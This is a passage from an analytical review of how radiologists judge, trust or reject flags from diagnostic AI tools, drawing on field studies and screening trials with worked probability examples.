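Radiologists can sometimes predict an error because they know what information the software lacks. For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) interviewed and observed radiologists over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. Some of these radiologists used one of two deep-learning tools, one for chest X-rays and the other for mammograms.

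The mammography tool rated each examination from 0 to 10 and often gave a 9 or 10 when the woman had a scar from breast surgery. A breast specialist explained that the tool did not have the patient's history, so she reinterpreted the supposed mass as scar tissue. She could check this reason against the woman's records, and it explained why the tool would make the same mistake with other patients.

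But the reason proves less than it seems to. If the tool gives a high score to nearly every breast with a scar, whether or not there is also a cancer, the score tells the radiologist almost nothing about such a breast. In terms of probability:

*P(high score | scar and cancer) ÷ P(high score | scar, no cancer) ≈ 1*

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the score doesn't change the odds of cancer, so the radiologist is right to ignore it. But that doesn't show that the breast is healthy. Cancer can return close to a surgical scar, and she must still use the image, her examination and the earlier mammograms to judge whether it has.

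The chest X-ray tool produced a similar conflict when it labelled cavities in a patient's lung as tuberculosis. A resident said that other diseases could leave the same cavities, and excluded tuberculosis based on the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes, which mentioned pneumonia. An Indian team had originally designed the tool mainly to detect tuberculosis, which is endemic in India. Such a tool might well flag the disease too often in a hospital where it is rare, but Anichini and colleagues did not test this.

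The radiologist didn't need to find a fault in the software's image analysis in either case. The breast specialist even said it was "right" that there was an opacity, but she objected to how it interpreted the opacity without the woman's history. Radiologists in the study also considered a woman's age, her family history and how a lump felt to the touch. Software can use some information of this kind. Users of e-ASPECTS can enter which side of the brain the symptoms point to, and when Mair and colleagues did so for 1,052 patients, the number for whom the program and the experts marked opposite sides fell from 38 to 3. Radiologists who discount an output because the software lacks the patient's history therefore have to recheck whether that is still true whenever the software changes.

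Radiologists also have tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words. One breast specialist said that sometimes something did not fit, and she would order another scan without being able to explain exactly why. This feeling may come from years of experience, but a colleague cannot look it up as they could a scar, and it does not show which of the software's other outputs to doubt.

Anichini and colleagues found that some radiologists let the software's output allay their own suspicions. A radiologist at a private hospital described wanting an extra image because of a slight asymmetry, then skipping it because the tool had not marked the spot. She called her own impression "very subjective". Another was reassured when the tool did not mark an opacity she had noticed.

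The radiologists dismissed their own suspicions about a spot when the tool left it unmarked. The tool lacked the patient's history whether or not it marked a spot, so they had reason to be cautious about both results. The interviewed radiologists seem to have remembered this mostly when the tool marked something. This may be because anyone who has read the file can recognize a false alarm on a scar, while nothing on the screen shows that an unmarked asymmetry would have looked more worrying next to last year's mammogram.

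### Learning when to check

*Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* (Galsgaard and Buch, 2025) describes staff at two Danish hospitals learning when to trust, question or override a tool. The study draws on 20 observation sessions and 24 interviews with 14 people in 2022 and 2023. One hospital used breast-screening software that replaced one of the two readers for women it rated as low risk.

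A breast radiologist there, called Theta, had begun to zoom in on the software's marks and look for errors in them "instead of reading the images objectively". The careful radiologists in Germany did the same kind of checking, but a reader who spends her effort on testing the marks has less left for the rest of the breast. Theta also found it easy to overrule a low-risk rating, but tended to recall women with a middling score even when nothing on the image justified it.

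Another radiologist, Eta, became more careful with the software's flags after a near miss. The software had flagged dense tissue in a woman's right breast, but two radiologists missed the cancer there. They recalled her only because of something else they had seen in the same breast. Eta examined her, found a large cancerous nodule in the flagged area, and from then on rechecked the software's flags, which took much more time per image. Eta had learned from a mistake by colleagues. Radiologists come across these less often than the software's mistakes, such as false flags on scars, which appear every week.

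The Danish interviews are also evidence against a simple link between experience and rejection. Two of the breast radiologists, Tau and Kappa, had worked in screening for over 30 years. Tau often ignored the software because it slowed the work down, and worried that radiologists would end up as its "machinist". Kappa called the work a collaboration and said that neither radiologist nor software could produce a perfect result alone. Experience differs from self-efficacy, but the two would be hard to separate in the German study.

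Galsgaard's related article, *Professional Expertise Practice Adaptation and Sense of Agency During AI Implementation* (2025), lists rechecking, vigilance and rejection among the ways staff at two Danish hospitals coped with such tensions. It also distinguishes four types of collaboration. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, which appears to describe the same research, explains these types. In "parallel expertise", clinicians and software each interpret the scan, so clinicians can compare the two results. In "forwarded expertise", the clinician passes on the software's decision. She may have no reading of her own to help her notice an error, let alone a pattern of errors.

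INSEAD Knowledge also describes a radiology department that encouraged clinicians to note where they differed from the software and to discuss the patterns. This would expose a belief that only one radiologist holds, or one that rests on a single memorable case. However, someone still has to find out who was right before a difference can be counted as an error. Impressions alone can also be favourable. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025), a technologist at a Swedish hospital said the software there very rarely flagged a false finding.

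At the other Danish hospital, the software made an error that fitted no pattern. It graded osteoarthritis on knee X-rays, and radiographers, who take the images but do not normally interpret them, passed the result to the patient. On the first day, a senior radiographer called Beta disagreed with the software and thought a knee showed no osteoarthritis. A senior radiologist agreed, and Beta overrode the protocol and sent the patient for an MRI scan.

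The developer said the cause was probably technical, which gave the team no way to tell which future X-rays to doubt. They considered having a person confirm every result, but that would have cancelled the savings the hospital hoped for. A radiologist suggested training the radiographers to verify the software, then withdrew the idea because it made no sense to ask people to trust a system they constantly had to double-check. The team kept the original procedure, under which radiologists would review the images two to three weeks later, and played down the error to the rest of the staff. Beta later regretted intervening and wished the response had been to see how the software did next time.

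But the radiographer on duty that day, Alfa, knew of no weakness in the software to look for, and so began to take an extra look at X-rays in general. Alfa compared them with the software's written reasons and asked a senior colleague whenever the two seemed to conflict badly.

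## What do radiologists do when they cannot see why the model disagrees?

Radiologists often cannot explain a disagreement by pointing to a known error. The software marks a spot that looks normal to them and gives no reason. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied this situation in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Radiologists in one department regularly worked through such disagreements and sometimes changed their minds. Those in the other two looked at the output but rarely used it.

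Starting in January 2019, the researchers watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Because the radiologists were also teaching students and residents, they often explained their reasoning aloud without the researchers asking.

The chest department's tool circled possible lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, on CT scans. The breast department's tool marked suspected masses and calcifications on mammograms. The paediatric department's tool estimated a child's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is, from a hand X-ray. All three used neural networks and gave results without explanations. Radiologists in every department formed their own opinion before they looked at the output.

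### Doubt and delay

In all three departments, the software disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed. The chest and breast tools usually marked extra areas. Less often, they did not mark something the radiologist had found.

When a model agreed with them, radiologists were relieved and finished their reports quickly, but when it disagreed, they had to guess why. A breast radiologist whom the study calls Dr. C could not tell why the model had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical to her. Dr. R, a paediatric radiologist, sometimes felt that a model's bone age estimate was wrong but couldn't say how, and then wondered whether "maybe I was off".

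Two of Dr. R's colleagues tried to work out what the tool was doing. Dr. D said they would perhaps disagree with it if it relied on the wrist bones. Radiologists there gave more weight to the fingers. Dr. A asked whether the tool did look at the wrist bones, and neither of them knew. Knowing that it did would have given them a reason to discount some of its results, but they had no way to check.

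In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier conference paper on the same hospital, Lebovitz (2019) reports that radiologists had hoped the tools would save time but spent longer on cases when they used them. One said the bone-age tool slowed her down because she saw its answer and didn't trust it. This evidence comes from observation and interviews, not a timed comparison, but a slowdown is plausible because a radiologist who takes a disagreement seriously has to look again, even if she keeps her original reading. Radiologists would normally ask a colleague only about cases they were unsure of, whereas the tools gave an opinion on every case.

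### Going back to the scan

When the software's marks puzzled them, chest radiologists used what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices, ways of relating the software's claim to their own. The radiologists could not question the software itself, so they went back to the scan.

A radiologist would zoom in on the marked area and scroll back and forth through the neighbouring slices. In their own searches, these radiologists read a white spot as a blood vessel if it continued from slice to slice, and as a possible nodule if it ended abruptly. They also adjusted the contrast to judge the marked area's size, shape and density, and opened earlier scans to see whether the area had changed.

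After Dr. T finished his own search, the tool showed him three nodules he had not reported. He examined each one, rejected the first and added the other two to his findings. Dr. F checked two unexpected marks more quickly and decided they were on parts of the bones protruding from the chest, which can look like nodules.

Neither man learned why the software had marked those places. Dr. T examined each spot more closely to see whether it looked like a nodule. That was enough to write the report, but it would not have helped him predict what the tool would do on the next patient.

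These radiologists thought the extra work was worthwhile. For example, when a technical fault stopped the tool's results from loading, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. Eventually she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly reported it without the tool.

### Looking at the output without using it

Breast radiologists usually glanced at a disputed mark and then, in Dr. G's words, blew it off. Dr. G said the tool would pick up any normal scar or stable calcium. Dr. Z dismissed a mark on a mass that had been there a couple of years earlier.

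They gave equally little weight to the absence of a mark. Some British readers of CAD-prompted mammograms had found a missing mark reassuring, but Dr. I said that nobody could cancel a biopsy just because the tool classified a worrying area as normal. This caution protects patients when the tool misses a cancer, but it may also lead to unnecessary tests. Dr. L once reviewed the case of a woman whom a colleague had called back for more images, and was surprised that the tool had not marked the area that worried the colleague. After looking at the new images, Dr. L judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, although nobody knew the woman's long-term outcome.

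Paediatric radiologists were more willing to doubt themselves, but had little evidence to re-examine. Dr. D put one boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook of standard images, learned nothing new and kept her estimate.

The format of the tool's answers also made its disagreements harder to understand. The textbook had one standard image for each year of age, so radiologists normally reported a whole year or a range between two years. The tool gave results such as 11 years 8 months, and Dr. D could not imagine how anyone would defend that precise a figure.

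Lebovitz found that paediatric radiologists corrected the tool in over 68% of cases, by one month to two and a half years. That figure probably overstates how often they rejected its judgement, because some changed any result that included months. Corrections also did not always affect the diagnosis. One radiologist gave a patient a bone age of 19 when the tool gave 17 years 4 months, and said the result was normal either way.

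Some radiologists adjusted to the tool instead. One said that she sometimes moved her estimate closer to the tool's. Another had started to report months as well as years, and attributed this to the tool's arrival. The tool's output could therefore change a radiologist's report even when she could not work out whether the output was right.

### Why only the chest department?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference between the three departments depends on whether the tool can reduce the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she has, and how much other evidence she can examine. Enthusiasm does not explain the difference, because they found similar, generally positive attitudes to AI in all three departments.

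| | Chest | Breast | Paediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality could be cancer | Little; radiologists found the task straightforward |
| Evidence to re-examine | Series of CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, health records, sometimes ultrasound | One hand X-ray and a textbook |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight bone ages a day, besides 40 to 50 other examinations |
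| Use of the output | Regular | Rare | Rare |

A chest radiologist's main difficulty is noticing nodules, so a circle on a CT scan helps by showing her a place she may have overlooked. She can then apply fairly explicit criteria, such as whether the nodule is larger than five millimetres or has grown. A breast radiologist has often already seen the marked area and is trying to decide what it is, so a mark with no reason attached helps her very little.

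Of the two departments that rarely used the output, breast radiology had plenty of evidence to go back to but almost no time, while paediatric radiology had only one image to look at again. The study can't show which condition mattered most, because its three departments differed in several ways at once. Another possible explanation is that the chest tool was better and deserved more attention. Published research had found that both cancer tools performed about as well as radiologists, but Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how often each was right at this hospital.

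The earlier paper also casts some doubt on the contrast between chest and breast radiologists. In 2019 Lebovitz grouped them together and wrote that both paused briefly over a disagreement but rarely changed a diagnosis in any meaningful way. The 2022 article, based on about twice as many cases, reports that chest radiologists regularly updated their opinions, though neither paper counts how often radiologists changed their minds.

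Both publications include a chest radiologist's remark that the tool occasionally finds something she had overlooked. In the 2019 version, she first says that she takes it "with a grain of salt" because it marks things that are normal, but the 2022 article omits this. Chest radiologists seem to have examined the marks more thoroughly than breast radiologists did, but it is unclear how often this changed a diagnosis.

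### Differences within one profession

The radiologists at the US hospital were all reading scans for patients. People elsewhere in the profession may see AI quite differently, and Scarbrough attributes such differences to whom they serve. Scarbrough's study drew on interviews with 40 people in English radiology: 16 front-line practitioners, 8 managers who were also practitioners, and 16 academics and officers of professional bodies.

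The front-line practitioners thought first of their patients and tended to see AI as an opponent that would cause needless recalls and interfere with their judgement. Managers thought of their organisation, which was short of staff, and saw AI as a way to run it more efficiently. The academics and officers thought of the whole profession and saw AI as a chance to develop it.

These opinions were about AI in general, so they cannot explain how anyone reacted to a particular output, but they do suggest why dismissing a mark troubles people. One practitioner imagined disregarding a mark and then learning that the woman had cancer, which she thought would be even worse than if a colleague had spotted it. A good reason for dismissing a mark also gives someone with this worry a defence she may need later.

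*Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026), based on 29 interviews, describes five orientations that clinicians take towards AI: withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine. These differ in how much AI influences a decision, how visible that influence is and how much authority the clinician gives AI. Clinicians may move between them as the risk, their responsibility or the clinical situation changes. The abstract describes the interviewees only as having "diverse clinical roles", so it is unclear whether any were radiologists.

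If radiologists shift in the same way, it would be a mistake to label one a rejecter after she rejects a single output. In the German stroke study, however, the researchers assigned each radiologist to a single way of responding. The concealed orientation also makes reliance harder to study, because a clinician who hides AI's influence may leave no sign of it in her report.

### Could an observer tell interrogation from explaining away?

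Interrogation can change a radiologist's mind, but it can also end with the output set aside, as explaining away does. The outcome therefore does not always distinguish the two. Lebovitz and colleagues count overruling the software as one of three possible results of interrogation, along with agreeing after reflection and combining the two views. Dr. F both interrogated the two marks and explained them away when he decided that they were on bone.

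Dr. F's case is hard to distinguish from some in the breast department. He looked quickly, named something harmless and moved on. Dr. Z also named something harmless and moved on, arguably with better evidence, since the mass was visible on earlier images. Yet the researchers present Dr. F as an example of engaging with the tool and Dr. Z as an example of not doing so.

The two practices differ in whether the radiologist would have changed her mind if her second look had supported the model. An observer cannot tell this from a single rejection. Clues include whether she opens an earlier scan, adjusts the contrast or gives her reason only after looking. But she may zoom in just to find support for a decision she has already made, and an expert may need only a second to check a spot properly.

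A simple calculation shows how little one rejection reveals. Suppose one radiologist examines every disputed mark and accepts one in 20, while another rejects them all. If the marks are independent of one another, a run of *n* rejections favours the second description by:

*1 ÷ 0.95ⁿ*

The likelihood ratio is 1.05 for one rejection, which is almost no evidence. It rises to 2.8 for 20 rejections in a row and about 22 for 60. An observer would therefore have to follow the same radiologist through dozens of disagreements before a lack of acceptances meant much.

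A single acceptance is more informative because it shows that the output can change a radiologist's mind. It doesn't show that the radiologist checked the output, and the paediatric radiologist who moved her estimates towards the tool's may have been deferring to it. Dr. T is the most convincing example in the study because he examined three marks on one scan and accepted only two, but the study does not report whether those two were nodules.

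Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists might question the model's outputs more if regulators required them to explain why they overruled one. This would give observers a written reason for each rejection, but Dr. G could have complied by writing "scar" without looking again.

### Doubting the software first

In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence in cardiac healthcare*, Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 clinicians at two English hospitals that had tried out a program for stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test of the heart under strain. Clinicians who interpret heart scans described whether they first doubt themselves or the program when the two disagree. The interviewees included cardiologists, cardiac physiologists and nurses, but the study lists no radiologists.

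When the program's report conflicted with their own reading, these clinicians questioned its accuracy before their own. One called clinicians "the gold standard". They had some reason for confidence because the program analysed only images and measurements, while they also knew the patient's history and had watched the patient during the test. They had less opportunity to examine a result than the chest radiologists did, because the program's report took 20 minutes or more to arrive and clinicians at one hospital normally told patients the diagnosis before they left the clinic.

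Their experience seemed to confirm that they were right to doubt the program. It had reported normal or low-risk results for some scans where the clinicians saw coronary artery disease, and further tests proved the clinicians right. One of these patients later had bypass surgery. A clinician at the same hospital said the program had never found disease that the clinicians had missed. However, as with dismissed prompts in breast screening, they had little chance to discover such a miss, because a patient they considered healthy might have no further tests.

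## How often is the model right when radiologists reject it?

A reason for rejecting a flag is good if it fits a much larger share of the tool's false flags than of its true ones. Radiologists see many false flags, so they usually have some idea how often a reason fits those, but they know much less about how often it would fit a flagged cancer.

### Testing a reason

Suppose a mammography tool raises 1,000 flags, and 100 of them mark cancers. A benign-looking pattern fits 450 of the 900 false flags and 10 of the cancers. Before the radiologist looks for the pattern, a flag has a 10% chance of marking a cancer. If the flag fits the pattern, the chance falls to 10 in 460, or 2.2%.

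Now suppose she applies the pattern loosely and counts anything that roughly resembles it. It then fits 720 of the false flags and 40 of the cancers, and the chance of cancer is 40 in 760, or 5.3%. If she rejects every such flag, she rejects 40 of the 100 cancers that the tool found. In terms of odds:

*odds of cancer given the pattern = odds for any flag × (share of cancers that fit ÷ share of false flags that fit)*

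The ratio in brackets is 0.2 for the strict version (10% ÷ 50%) and 0.5 for the loose one (40% ÷ 80%). If the ratio were 1, the reason would be worthless.

When she loosened the pattern, she rejected 300 more flags, of which 270 were false and 30 were cancers. Their 10% chance of cancer is the same as for any other flag, so her reason for rejecting them doesn't help her tell false flags from cancers. She would hardly notice, because the share of her rejections that are correct would only fall from 98% to 95%.

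In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI programs on about 130,000 Norwegian screening mammograms. Two experienced radiologists then reviewed 240 examinations that both programs had scored in their top 5%. Of these, 120 were from women who stayed free of cancer and 120 were from women whose cancer the screening had found. Calcifications alone accounted for 72% of one program's marks in the healthy women and 68% of the other's, but only 25% of the cancers.

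Slightly under 90% of scores in the top 5% are false alarms, so the mix of false alarms and cancers among the example's 1,000 flags is close to realistic. "It's only calcium" would fit about 645 of the false flags and 25 of the cancers, so a flag that fits this explanation has a 3.7% chance of being cancer. A radiologist who rejected every such flag would reject a quarter of the flagged cancers.

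A narrower reason for rejecting a flag is more reliable. One program marked diffuse calcium, scattered through the breast, in 23 of the 120 healthy women, and none of the 120 cancers looked like that. The true share of cancers with this appearance could still be as high as about 2.5%, but even then a flag on diffuse calcium would have less than a 1.5% chance of being cancer.

These figures probably make both reasons look better than they are. Martiniussen and colleagues included healthy women only if two radiologists had originally read their mammograms as normal, and they included only cancers that radiologists had caught. The comparison therefore leaves out cancers that radiologists look at and dismiss as harmless, which are the ones a bad reason would fit best.

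### Real patterns with cancers behind them

The review of chest X-rays that traced false alarms to nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels gives good reason to think such errors will recur in other patients. A lung nodule shows up as a roundish white spot, and so does a vessel that points straight at the viewer. Radiographers try to position patients so that the shoulder blades are clear of the lungs, but when this fails, the edge of the bone can look like a nodule.

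But *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* also describes an 85-year-old man whose X-ray a radiologist had reported as normal. The software flagged a possible nodule at the left edge of his chest, behind the shoulder blade. The nodule was easier to see on an X-ray six months later, when the bone no longer covered it. It was a stage 3b lung cancer. The first radiologist never saw the flag, because the researchers ran the software on old images. But a radiologist who dismissed it as "the usual shoulder blade" would have missed the cancer, even though shoulder blades are a known source of false alarms.

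The same thing could happen with vessels. In several patients the software flagged the hilum, the crowded area where the large vessels and airways enter the lung. The original reports noted nothing abnormal there, and two specifically described the hilar shadows as normal. CT scans 9 to 16 months later showed large tumours.

The review presents cases chosen for teaching and doesn't report how often they occur. It shows that shoulder blades cause false flags, but not how many such flags there are for each cancer behind a shoulder blade. A radiologist who can't estimate that ratio can sometimes check a flag with another X-ray instead, as the man's second X-ray shows.

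### Two studies with opposite results

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the study of children with brittle bones, reports 86 conflicts in which at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the tool. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, or 88%. In 24 of those 76, the tool had marked a fracture that wasn't there, for example at the growth plate of a thigh bone, and in the other 52 it had missed a fracture.

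Goh and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Singapore. In the most common type of conflict, the software flagged a cancer that the reader did not report. These cases made up 49% of the conflicting readings for consultants and 60% for junior residents.

The readers could apparently see the software's scores when they made these errors. Each of them read the mammograms once without the software and once with it, and the counts fit only the session with it. Combining the counts with the readers' accuracy in that session gives the same result for every group of readers, which is that the software caught 79.6% of the cancers. If the readers' unaided accuracy is used instead, the result differs between groups, which can't be right because the software and the cases were the same.

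On that reading, the consultants rejected 157 correct flags and 79 false ones, so the software was right in two thirds of the flags they rejected. For junior residents it was right in 74%. (Some readers may not have thought of these as rejections, because they could choose among several cutoffs.)

The consultants were still fairly good at telling the software's correct flags from its false ones. The counts imply that they rejected 20% of the correct flags and 86% of the false ones. The ratio of those two rates is 0.23, almost as good as in the strict pattern in the example.

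### Case mix and fit

The software could be right in two thirds of the rejected flags because half the women in the set had cancer. Suppose the same consultants and software screened 10,000 women, of whom 60 had cancer, and made errors at the same rates. The consultants would reject about 785 false flags and 9 correct ones, so the software would be right about once in 85 rejections. Those 9 cancers would still be a fifth of the 48 cancers the software flagged. In a clinic, a radiologist can therefore be right in nearly every rejection and still dismiss a good part of the cancers the software finds.

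This calculation assumes that cancers are as easy to see in a screening clinic as in the experiment. That is doubtful, because the experiment included mammograms of women who were already having tests for a suspected problem.

Case mix matters in the fracture study too. Of the 107 examinations, 61% included a fracture, so the tool had many chances to miss one. If the same tool were used on X-rays of mostly uninjured children, false positives would make up a larger share of the conflicts.

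The two tools also suited their patients to different degrees. The developers had not specifically trained the fracture tool on children with brittle bones, whose old breaks and metal rods can make an X-ray look strange. In an earlier study of other children, the tool had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%, but in the children with brittle bones the figures per examination were 86% and 57%. The radiologists, by contrast, all had a special interest in children's imaging. In Singapore, the software distinguished cancers from healthy breasts about as well as the consultants did and better than the residents.

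A poor fit can appear after a hospital has tested a tool. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes Google's mammography software, which did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. When 12 sites then tried it on new patients, without letting it affect their care, the distribution of the data had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating. Without that correction, the share of false flags could have changed, leaving radiologists with an outdated sense of how often to doubt the software.

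The fracture study also made the radiologists look better by counting only majority readings, because five specialists who agree are less likely to be wrong than one alone. The tool was usually wrong when it disagreed with a majority, but it could often correct an individual radiologist. When the radiologists read the images again with the tool's output, each changed about 50 of 336 readings on average. About 37 of those changes matched the tool's output, and 83% of the 37 were corrections.

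Radiologists were right 89% of the time when they added a fracture the tool had marked, but only 54% of the time when they deleted one it had left unmarked. They may have made some of these changes simply because they were looking again after two months.

### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

We can compare how radiologists treat flags from software and from colleagues using ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. Two radiologists and a program called Insight MMG each read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues published an analysis of these decisions in *Radiology* in March 2025. The first two columns of figures in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, which reproduces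 their results. The last column is the product of those two.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Software alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

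The radiologists recalled women three times as often when one colleague had flagged the mammogram as when only the software had. But they found cancer in 22% of the women recalled after the software's flag and only 3.4% of those recalled after the colleague's. Even when both radiologists had flagged the mammogram but the software had not, 2.5% of the recalled women had cancer.

Dembrower's team concluded that radiologists rely on the two sources differently, and that this could hide some of the software's benefit. The 22% describes only the women the radiologists recalled, so it does not show that they wrongly dismissed many cancers among the other 95%.

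The gap could arise without any bias. Suppose the panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it puts above 3%, regardless of who or what flagged her. If most of the software's flags are on obviously harmless calcium and a few are on obvious tumours, the panel will recall few of those women, and many of the women recalled will have cancer. If colleagues mostly flag borderline shadows, the panel will recall more of the women they flag, but a smaller share of those recalled will have cancer. The Norwegian study makes this plausible, because one of its two programs was the same product and mostly marked calcium in healthy women. Dembrower's team also acknowledged that the mammograms the software flagged might have had less obvious signs. They planned to check for missed cancers once enough time had passed for them to appear.

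### Flags that researchers followed up

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) did have that follow-up. The researchers took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and knew which of the women were diagnosed with cancer in the next 39 months. They replaced the second human reader with Google's software, and 22 readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated as they would in their clinics.

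The published rates imply that the first reader or the software had flagged about 5,800 women, 8% of whom had cancer by the end of follow-up. The pairs of readers dismissed roughly 4,000 of these flags. About 3% of the women they dismissed had cancer, compared with 20% of those they recalled, so the readers' reasons were useful on the whole.

The 3% still included 93 women with cancer whom the software had recalled before the pairs overruled it. The original screening had found the cancer in 13 of them, 28 developed symptoms before their next appointment, and the next round of screening, three years later, found the cancer in the other 52.

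The software may not have been right about all 93, since some of the later cancers may not have been visible yet. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. The software marked the right place in 44 of them, though in 20 of these it also marked other places. In four women with more than one cancer, it found one and missed another. In the remaining 36 it marked only the wrong place, so a reader could correctly reject the mark and still miss the woman's cancer.

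Earlier mammograms seem to make readers more confident in a rejection, whether or not it is correct. Martiniussen and colleagues' reviewers, who knew that none of the women had cancer, called 93% of the flagged examinations plainly normal when they had earlier images, compared with 58% when they didn't. In London, earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women for whom readers wrongly overruled the software, but for only about half of all the cases they arbitrated with the software. This may be because a slow-growing cancer looks much the same as it did three years before.

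The pairs also dismissed correct flags from human readers. Before arbitration, two human readers had flagged 51 of the cancers that were found later, and the pairs recalled 21 of these women. The first reader and the software had flagged 124, and the pairs recalled 31. Arbitration removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early, though it also prevented almost 3,900 false recalls. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports a similar risk in a programme with only human readers. Women whose mammograms were discussed and dismissed at a consensus meeting had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared.

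### Why experience may not correct a bad reason

Most radiologists never get a count like the London one. They learn what happened to the women they recall, most of whom turn out to be healthy. In the Swedish trial, 78% of the women recalled on the software's flag alone were healthy, and each of these results is another example of the software being wrong. Radiologists seldom hear about the cancers among the flags they reject, which would be examples of the software being right.

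Suppose a radiologist rejects 30 flags for a worthless reason, and each has a 10% chance of marking a cancer. If she learned every outcome, she would have a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of hearing about no cancers. If she learned one outcome in five, that chance would be about 55% (0.98³⁰), and hearing about none would give her more faith in her reason.

A supposedly known outcome may also be uncertain. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers at a US hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had impressive published results but performed disappointingly in the hospital's own trials. When the managers looked for the cause, they began to doubt whether the answers they had used to score the tools were correct, because for most cases these were the opinions of one or two colleagues.

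The hospital checked the two breast cancer tools against biopsies or a three-month follow-up where it had them, but for most cases it relied on a single radiologist's judgement. One manager objected that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong. For a tool that sorted chest X-rays, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because that suited how they planned to use the tool. After the change, a flag on an enlarged heart counted as false instead of correct.

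Expert opinion is an especially weak standard for judging rejections, because the colleague who checks a flag may make the same mistake as the radiologist. If 20 of 1,000 rejected flags mark real disease and the colleague recognises only eight of them, the software will appear to have been right in 0.8% of the rejections instead of 2%.

The way each study established the correct diagnosis may explain part of the contrast between the fracture study and the Singapore one. Goh and colleagues confirmed the cancers by biopsy. In the fracture study, two consultant paediatric radiologists decided what counted as a fracture. They were better informed than the seven readers because they also had the children's earlier X-rays and clinical details. But they belonged to the same specialty, so some of the 88% may reflect how often paediatric radiologists agree with one another.

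No biopsy can later confirm a bone age. The managers found that hospitals used different atlases and methods, that experts disagreed with each other, and that the same expert could give a different answer on another day. So a radiologist could change the bone-age tool's estimates for a bad reason throughout her career without anyone being able to prove her wrong.

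## Which of the model's errors do radiologists fail to catch?

When software flags a healthy area, the radiologist can look there, find a nipple shadow or an old calcium deposit, and reject the flag for that reason. But nothing directs her to a cancer that the software leaves unmarked. If she hasn't noticed it herself, her reading matches the software's output, and she has no discrepancy to explain.

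One would therefore expect radiologists to catch most of the software's false flags but overlook many of its misses. Experiments since the early 2000s support the expectation about misses fairly well, but their results on false flags conflict.

### Help and harm in the CAD trial

In a trial of the ImageChecker CAD tool, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without prompts. The trial found that the prompts had no significant effect on accuracy. Readers failed to recall 24.7% of the cancers without prompts and 24.2% with them.

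Alberdi and colleagues obtained the trial's data and examined the decisions behind that average. They first calculated how much the prompts could have helped. Without prompts, readers made 2,994 decisions about women with cancer and got 741 wrong. For 314 of those errors, the tool had marked the cancer in the right place. If the prompts had corrected all of these and caused no new errors, readers would have missed only 14.3% of the cancers. But even with prompts, they made 279 wrong decisions about correctly marked cancers.

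The researchers then examined the decisions that changed between the two readings. Where the tool had marked the cancer correctly, 147 decisions changed for the better and 113 for the worse. Where it had missed the cancer or marked only the wrong place, 73 changed for the better and 89 for the worse. The odds that a change was for the worse were therefore 0.77 when the tool was right (113 ÷ 147) and 1.22 when it was wrong (89 ÷ 73). Many of these changes probably occurred because people are inconsistent when they read the same film twice, but that would not explain why the odds depended on whether the tool was right.

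The clearest change was among healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of them without the tool and 9.7% with it. When the tool placed at least one false prompt on a healthy woman's mammogram, the rate hardly changed, from 18.9% without the tool to 20.0% with it. So readers mostly resisted the false prompts, but the absence of prompts led them to wrongly recall fewer healthy women.

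The prompts also tended to help readers detect cancers that fewer than about 60% of them missed unaided, but to make harder cancers more difficult to detect. A likely reason is that the tool failed on the cancers that readers also found hard. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers that the tool got wrong, compared with 14% of those it marked correctly. Chance is a less likely explanation because it would tend to produce the opposite pattern, in which a cancer that an unusual number of readers happened to miss the first time is missed by fewer the next.

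These counts may slightly overstate how well the readers did. Alberdi told AuntMinnieEurope, in *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, that a reader might recall a woman because of a suspicious spot unrelated to the tool's mark. The trial counted her recall as correct even if that spot was not the cancer either.

### Cancers without a prompt

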